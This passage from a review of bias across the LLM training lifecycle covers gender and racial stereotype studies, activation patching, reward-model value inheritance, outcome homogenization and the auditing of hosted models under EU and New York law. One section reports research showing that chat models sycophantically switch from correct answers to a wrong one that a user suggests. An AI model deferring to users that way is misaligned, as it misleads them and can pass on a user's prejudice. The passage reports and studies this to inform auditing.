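In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had four versions of OLMo 3 write stories about workers in 15 occupations without specifying the workers' gender. The odds that a character was a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after instruction training, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. If half the base model's characters were women, the shares for the later versions would be 70%, 73% and 76%. Different prompts may explain some of the first increase, but the three later versions received the same prompts, so the prompts can't explain the rise from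 2.31 to 3.14.

One would not have predicted this shift from the instruction data, which contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones and associated most of the 15 occupations mainly with men. Here too, the overall share of women rose while differences between occupations persisted.

Later training also affected how the models wrote about people whose gender the prompt did specify, which an auditor who counted only men and women would miss. Stories about men became more varied in content at every stage. Stories about women became slightly more varied after instruction training, but after the later stages they were not significantly more varied than the base model's.

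### Swapping activations between base and chat models

If stereotypes keep roughly the same order through later training, the chat model may still be using what the base model learned. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tested this with activation patching. An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes for one word at one layer. Patching replaces an activation during a run to find out what depends on it. The researchers used StereoSet's pairs of sentences about gender, race and professions. In a pair where one sentence calls Italians lazy and the other calls them diligent, for example, they measured how much more probable the model found the stereotypical version. The test has three runs:

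1. In the clean run, the model processes both sentences normally, and the researchers store its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embedding of "Italy", which disrupts the cue for the stereotype.
3. In the patched run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back one stored activation.

Let $L$ be the model's preference for the stereotypical version, measured as a difference in log probability. The share of the preference that the patch restores is

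$$\frac{L_{\text{patched}}-L_{\text{corrupted}}}{L_{\text{clean}}-L_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the preference is 0.30 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.25 in the patched run, the patch restores 75% of what the noise removed. Repeating this for every word and layer shows where the preference depends on the group's name.

Yahia and colleagues then put the base model's stored activation into the chat model's corrupted run, and vice versa. In small versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, the swapped activations restored about as much as the model's own did. They should have restored much less if later training had reorganised these representations. The layers that mattered were also much the same before and after later training.

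This is good evidence that chat models can still use the base model's representations of these words. It is weaker evidence about a distinct representation of bias, because an activation for "Italy" reflects everything the model has computed about the word, including which country it is. Any preference that depends on the country would therefore return with the activation. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the test measured the probability of prewritten sentences rather than replies to users. In the study of Chilean surnames, strong associations in chat models hardly affected their decisions.

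The strength of the stereotypes changed modestly with later training. Stereotypes about professions became 14.1% stronger in OLMo 2 and 9.7% stronger in Qwen2.5, but 8.9% weaker in Llama 3.2. In all three models, gender stereotypes were the strongest and racial stereotypes the weakest, before and after this training.

Yahia and colleagues also measured bias at more than 780 points during the training of various models. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, most of the increase in bias came in the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was acquiring basic language skills, and scores then stayed roughly level. Ordinary later training didn't remove the bias, and the researchers infer that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining. Their evidence doesn't rule out targeted training afterwards, however, and Arzaghi and colleagues had already reduced a measured stereotype by around 90% in models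 that had finished pretraining.

### Inherited values in reward models

Preference training can give a base model's biases a second route into the chat model. Developers often train a reward model to score answers, then train the chat model to produce answers that score well. The reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, so it may bring that model's biases into the training signal.

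*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines biases in values, rather than biases about social groups, in ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma. Each model scored every entry in its vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma gave relatively higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love". The Llama and Gemma language models showed the same difference, even before instruction training.

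The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, with the same preference data and settings. Each example contributes a loss of

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(\text{preferred answer})-r(\text{other answer})\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score. With about 77,000 examples, the gap between the two narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. It took about 100,000 examples to largely remove the gap, and which of two datasets the examples came from made little difference. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 examples. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed after more than 630,000, though that team had used a method designed to preserve more of the original model.

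This experiment tests the weaker transfer hypothesis by replacing the starting model and keeping the later data fixed. The result supports the hypothesis for these values. A plausible reason is that the loss depends only on differences between the answers in each pair. If few pairs involve a choice between freedom and love, training is unlikely to change how the model ranks them, just as fine-tuning on women's faces did not correct an error about men. The same could happen with a social group that the preference data rarely mention, but Christian and colleagues did not test this. They measured the reward models' scores, not the behaviour of chat models trained with them.

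### Biases that appear after pretraining

Later training can also reduce one form of a bias while increasing another. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 3 70B. The base model agreed with 49.6% of statements linking Black people to negative concepts, and the chat model agreed with 8.1%. But when asked to assign the words "black" and "white" to negative concepts, the base model chose "black" 64.1% of the time and the chat model 91.4%. An unbiased model would choose it half the time. This result depended on the wording, and the chat model's figure was 38.5% when the prompts used racial names.

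Two other studies found less change in such indirect measures. In *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025), preference training reduced openly stated bias in two small Llama models but left implicit bias roughly unchanged. Early experiments in *Aligning to What?* (2025) suggested that preference training had no meaningful effect on covert racial bias, regardless of the method, dataset or base model. A low bias score on direct questions is therefore poor evidence that a chat model has lost the base model's associations.

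The clearest case of a problem that a base-model audit would miss comes from outside research on social bias. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, gave models multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue. In one version, the user suggests a wrong answer, which tests for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Other versions include an irrelevant fact or worked examples with wrong answers. The researchers counted how often a model that answered correctly without the cue switched to the wrong answer the cue suggested.

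Llama's base model abandoned correct answers 11 times, while its chat version did so about 5,950 times. The base versions of Gemma, Mistral and OLMo 2 did so between 1.2% and 3.9% as often as their chat versions. These counts exaggerate the contrast, because a base model that answers fewer questions correctly has fewer correct answers to abandon. But the share of correct answers abandoned by OLMo 2 rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after instruction training, so differences in accuracy don't explain most of the effect.

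Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the base models' activations could separate the prompts on which the chat model gave in from those on which it did not. When the user suggested an answer, the AUROC was 0.70 in the base models and 0.83 in the chat models. For five other kinds of cue, it averaged 0.54 in the base models (0.52 with the cue removed) and 0.73 in the chat models. Someone auditing only the base model could not have obtained even the 0.70, because the labels came from the chat model's behaviour.

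Sycophancy could contribute to discrimination. If a recruiter writes "I think he is the stronger candidate" above two résumés, a chat model that tends to agree would pass on the recruiter's prejudice, regardless of what the model had learned about men and women.

Qwen2.5 was the exception, as its base model switched about 5,580 times, more than its chat version's 3,680. Qwen's developers had used earlier chat models to filter the pretraining data and to write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest this may be part of the reason, though they could not test it. A base model trained partly on chat models' output may already have tendencies that other models acquire only in later training.

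## Auditing in practice when many systems share one model

An audit of one firm's software can't show whether other firms are rejecting the same people. Suppose two firms screen the same 1,000 applicants, 500 men and 500 women, and each firm wrongly rejects 50 men and 50 women. An auditor of either firm would find an error rate of 10% and no gap between the sexes. If the firms' errors were independent, about 10 people would be wrongly rejected by both. If the actual number is 40, a small group of applicants is being wrongly rejected by both firms far more often than chance would predict.

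Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this outcome homogenization. They measure it by comparing the share of people whom all $k$ systems fail with the share that chance predicts:

$$H=\frac{\Pr[\text{all } k \text{ systems fail the person}]}{\prod_{i=1}^{k}\Pr[\text{system } i \text{ fails the person}]}$$

In the example, the share expected by chance is $0.1\times0.1=1\%$ and the observed share is 4%, so the ratio is 4. A ratio of 1 would match chance. "Failure" can mean an error or, where nobody can say who deserved the job, any rejection.

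The ratio's maximum depends on the systems' failure rates. Two systems that each fail 10% of people can reach a ratio of 10, but two that each fail 40% can't exceed 2.5. An auditor should therefore report the number of people as well as the ratio.

A ratio above 1 also doesn't prove that the systems share anything. Suppose half the résumés are clear and each firm misjudges 2% of them, while the other half are confusing and each firm misjudges 18%. Each firm's overall error rate is 10%, so multiplying the two rates predicts that both firms will misjudge the same applicant 1% of the time. Even if their errors on any given résumé are independent, the actual figure is 1.64%, a ratio of 1.64. To attribute the overlap to a shared model, an auditor has to compare systems that share it with systems that don't.

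A version for groups multiplies the systems' failure rates within each group and averages the results across groups. For the two firms above it would be exactly 1, because men and women have the same failure rates, so an auditor who looked only at groups would miss the 40 people.

### Whether sharing makes systems fail the same people

People who screen résumés differ in their prejudices. Bommasani and colleagues cite a study in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions, so an applicant rejected by one firm could reasonably try another. Software may reduce this variation. By 2021, 700 companies used hiring tools from a single vendor, HireVue. According to the component-sharing hypothesis, systems built from the same data or the same model are more likely to fail the same people.

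The researchers first tested the effect of sharing training data, using German credit records, US census surveys and a third dataset. For example, they trained three models on the census data to predict whether a person had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. They compared models that all learned from the same sample of people with models that each had their own sample of the same size from the same population. They repeated this with four types of model, from logistic regression to small neural networks.

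Sharing the sample generally raised the ratio. The error rates stayed almost identical, so an auditor who compared only accuracy could not have told the two conditions apart. The ratio did not always rise, partly because it is unstable when few people fail in every system, as was the case here. In the census data, the ratio for individuals was consistently higher than the ratio for racial groups, which stayed close to 1.

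The results for shared foundation models were mixed. For images, Bommasani and colleagues built systems to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities by training a linear head on frozen CLIP, fine-tuning CLIP, or training the same type of network from random weights. If sharing a model makes failures more alike, the systems using the frozen encoder should have the most shared failures and those with no shared encoder the fewest. Instead, the networks trained from random weights were the most homogeneous, followed by those using the frozen encoder and then the fine-tuned ones.

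The paper suggests that the networks trained from random weights all picked up the quirks of one collection of celebrity photographs, whereas CLIP was trained on a much wider range of images. If so, building systems on a shared model could make their failures *less* alike than training each one from scratch on the same narrow dataset.

For text, they adapted RoBERTa to four tasks, including sorting news articles and detecting hate speech. Frozen encoders again gave more homogeneous results than fine-tuned ones. But a method that left 99.92% of the weights unchanged gave about the same result as full fine-tuning, so counting shared weights is a poor way to predict shared failures. The text results are weaker evidence because the four datasets contain different people and the researchers could compare only gender groups.

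The most consistent finding is that frozen encoders produced more shared failures than fine-tuned ones, which makes sense if fine-tuning makes systems less alike. The experiments did not cover firms that prompt the same chat model. Their systems share every weight, and the firms add no training data of their own. The hypothesis predicts a high ratio in this case, but someone would have to measure it.

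Measuring it requires outcomes for the same people from several firms, which no single firm has. An auditor could instead send identical test résumés through several firms' systems and count how many every system rejects. A high ratio would still need interpreting, because when there are more applicants than jobs, some people will be rejected everywhere however good the software is. Bommasani and colleagues accept that whether this is unjust depends on the circumstances.

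### What developers and deployers can each see

The developer of a shared model has its weights and training data and can run any of the association tests, probes or interventions that researchers have used, but usually doesn't know which applicants, patients or commenters the model will be used on. The deployer, the firm that uses the model in a product or in its own work, knows the task and can collect decisions and outcomes. But a deployer that has access to the model only through an interface can't probe its internal activations, erase an attribute from them or retrain the model from a different starting point, so it may be unable to find the cause of a gap it measures between groups.

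*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a division of labour based on this difference. It would give providers mostly indirect duties, because nobody yet understands well enough how bias in a pretrained model reaches the systems built on it. A blanket repair could also do damage. A model altered so that it can't produce racist language might fail at useful work such as recognising the clauses in old property deeds that barred people of certain races from owning a home.

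Under the proposal, providers would fund research into which biases survive pretraining and fine-tuning, or release enough information for outsiders to do that research. They would also disclose who uses their models and for what. Deployers would disclose which social groups their users belong to, how their systems personalise answers, what they use the model for, and any changes they have made to it. They would also evaluate their systems before and after release, on both real and artificial data, and let outsiders do the same. Some of these disclosures could go only to auditors and public agencies, because a record of users' ethnicity or sexuality can put those users at risk.

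The list of customers would help most with outcome homogenization. An investigator who knows that six employers in one city use the same model knows where to look for people whom all six reject. But someone would still have to match applicants across the six firms or send test applications to each.

Raman and colleagues don't ask providers to disclose their pretraining data, arguing that it is often proprietary and that researchers don't yet know how to interpret it. This seems too cautious for some models, since researchers have already linked CLIP's associations to its training data. A deployer could also use a rough summary of the data to decide which groups to test first.

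Auditing is also difficult because other firms' components often sit between a model and the finished product. These include hidden instructions, databases that supply extra text, safety filters and stored user preferences. Each firm usually sees and controls only its own components. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) argue that auditors mostly examine either the model alone or the finished product, and so miss how the components in between affect one another.

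One example is an employer's mental health chatbot. An employee types "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the combined text as a crisis. The chatbot then receives a crisis plan in its input and responds accordingly, and the employer receives a formal report. No part has obviously malfunctioned, and an auditor who tested the language model with only the original sentence would see nothing wrong.

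The paper is an argument with no experiments, so it doesn't show how common such effects are. A similar effect has been measured in SteerViT, whose bias came from the layers linking its frozen parts. Testing combinations also takes a lot of work. Five parts with three settings each give 243 combinations, and AI agents may choose their tools while they work, so nobody can list every combination in advance.

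An audit of the finished product captures the combined effect in the cases it tests. Neumann and Singh accept this but object that such an audit often can't show what caused the problem or who should fix it. They recommend that firms record how data change as they pass between parts, but leave the methods for later research.

### When the audited model changes

An auditor also has to know that the model hasn't changed since it was tested. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, repeated one audit over thirteen months to find out how long its results would stay valid. Language models from five providers acted as a venture capital investor. Each was given a startup pitch and a short profile of the founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. The profiles differed only in the founder's university and in the name and pronouns, which signalled gender and one of six origins. The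 audit took 248,400 calls to the models, in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026.

The most persistent preference, which appeared in all sixteen runs of the main pitch, was for founders from Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua over those from three less prestigious universities. Women also received more than men in all sixteen runs. Where a founder studied is not a legally protected trait, and some investors would defend favoring prestigious universities, so the study is better evidence of how long a measured bias lasts than of unlawful discrimination.

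The models did not last as well. The table shows what had happened to the four models from the first audit by October 2026, and compares the elite premium in each with that in the provider's newer model. The premium is the average extra investment in euros, and the effect size is in brackets.

| Provider | Status of the 2025 model | Premium, 2025 model | Premium, newer model in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
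| OpenAI | Available, with shutdown set for January 2027 | 16,950 (0.47) | 24,987 (0.34) |
| Google | Shut down in June 2026 | 32,141 (0.42) | 21,051 (0.41) |
| DeepSeek | Withdrawn in May 2026 from the service used for the audit | 31,421 (0.24) | 75,055 (0.77) |
| Mistral | Retired in May 2026 | 24,084 (0.23) | 19,691 (0.51) |

For OpenAI and Mistral, the premium in euros and the effect size moved in opposite directions. Mistral's premium shrank, but its effect size more than doubled because the newer model's investments varied much less. As with WEAT, an auditor who reported only the effect size would mislead readers about the change.

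DeepSeek's newer model showed less bias in how much money founders received, but more in which founders received any. Among founders who received money, the elite premium fell from 30,435 to 9,403 euros. But the gap between elite and other founders in the chance of receiving any money rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. If a regulator had tested only the premium, the newer model would have looked much fairer.

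GPT-4.1, the OpenAI model still available in the second year, seemed to change between the two years, although Facchini requested the same dated version and used exactly the same prompts. The elite effect fell from 0.47 to 0.37, and a premium of 0.30 for founders with French names disappeared. Nine effects tested jointly differed significantly between the years ($p=0.005$), but no single change was significant after correction when each name counted as one observation.

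This is only moderate evidence that the provider altered something. The 2025 responses carried no record of which model produced them, and too few runs were repeated to show how much a model varies from day to day. When Facchini repeated the audit five weeks after the second one, GPT-4.1 gave almost the same elite effect, 0.38. But the effect for OpenAI's newer model fell from 0.34 to 0.17 in those five weeks, and had drifted from 0.27 to 0.42 within a single earlier run, so some models' results are unstable anyway.

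The providers' own documents are firmer evidence that models can change without an auditor noticing. On 8 October 2026 Google began answering requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and announced this in a changelog rather than in the model's responses. Anthropic returned one model to service with the same weights and a new safety filter. OpenAI and Mistral both say they give six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, but both gave three months for the models in the study. None of the public contracts that Facchini read guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same.

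### Relying on someone else's audit

These results complicate the argument that auditing a shared model once is cheaper than auditing hundreds of downstream systems. If two hundred firms rely on one audit and the provider replaces the model, they all lose their evidence at once, perhaps without knowing it. The replacement could also introduce the same new error into all their products. But the provider knows when it changes the model, and could repeat the shared part of the audit once for everybody.

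The direction of a bias seems to be more stable than its size. In October 2026, Facchini ran six models on six pitches and found a significant elite premium in 33 of the 36 combinations, with all three exceptions from one model. But in each of the other five models, the premium on some pitches was between 1.6 and 2.7 times as large as on others. A firm can therefore use an old audit to decide what to test for, but not to establish that today's model meets a numerical limit.

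Facchini recommends testing a provider's successive models as a class, labeling every response with the version that produced it, and auditing again whenever the model changes. The version label is probably the most useful of these, since without it a firm can't tell whether any audit applies. A fixed version name also helps, though the results for GPT-4.1 suggest it may not be enough.

A firm that downloads a model's weights and runs its own copy can avoid this problem, because nobody else can alter or retire that copy. An upstream audit of those exact weights still applies to the copy the firm downloaded, though it can become a poor guide if the firm fine-tunes the model or the firm's applicants change. Hospitals that could reach the X-ray encoder only through its provider's interface would not have this protection, even though they treat the encoder as frozen.

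### Where the law puts the duty

According to Facchini, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers since July 2023 to commission an independent bias audit of the AI tools they use in hiring, and the result counts as evidence for up to a year. A hosted language model can be withdrawn before then. If an auditor had examined the four models of September 2025 under such a rule, three of the results would have remained valid for three to four months after the model or the service ended.

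According to Raman and colleagues, the law also exempted tools with human oversight, although studies have found that such oversight often fails to prevent bias. And since each audit covers one employer's tools, it wouldn't reveal that several employers had rejected the same applicants.

The European Union's AI Act places its main duty to look for bias on the provider of a high-risk system, meaning the firm that develops the system or puts it on the market for a use such as recruitment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, describes this duty in its ninth recital: providers must have practices for detecting, preventing and correcting biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. A recruitment firm that builds its own résumé ranker on a public encoder would probably have to do this itself, whatever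 the encoder's provider has tested.

The recital allows the provider of the shared model to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, but does not require it to. Testing for bias often requires such data, including people's ethnic origin, and European law restricts its use. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process this data to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends that permission, where strictly necessary and with safeguards, to firms that deploy high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. This removes one legal obstacle for the forum with the toxicity filter, though the forum still has to obtain the data.

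The duty does not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, the rules for the listed high-risk uses start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. The delay is partly due to unfinished technical standards. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. According to the recital, the permission to process sensitive data should apply earlier, so that providers can begin testing before they have to.

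A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose models and has applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission points providers of these models to a code of practice, which Raman and colleagues criticise for concentrating on serious incidents and malfunctions rather than the accumulated effects of biased outputs. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any technical standards for these models.

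The firm that sells a high-risk system must also monitor it throughout its life, even if the system depends on a model that another company can change. Facchini found no rule in the Act on how much notice the model's provider must give. In medical imaging, users of shared models currently have to deal with fairness themselves. Baxter and Germani (2026) suggest in *Foundational values for foundation models* that regulators there could require audits of both the shared model and each system built on it. Until a law requires notice of changes or a record of model versions, a firm that wants either has to negotiate for it in its contract.
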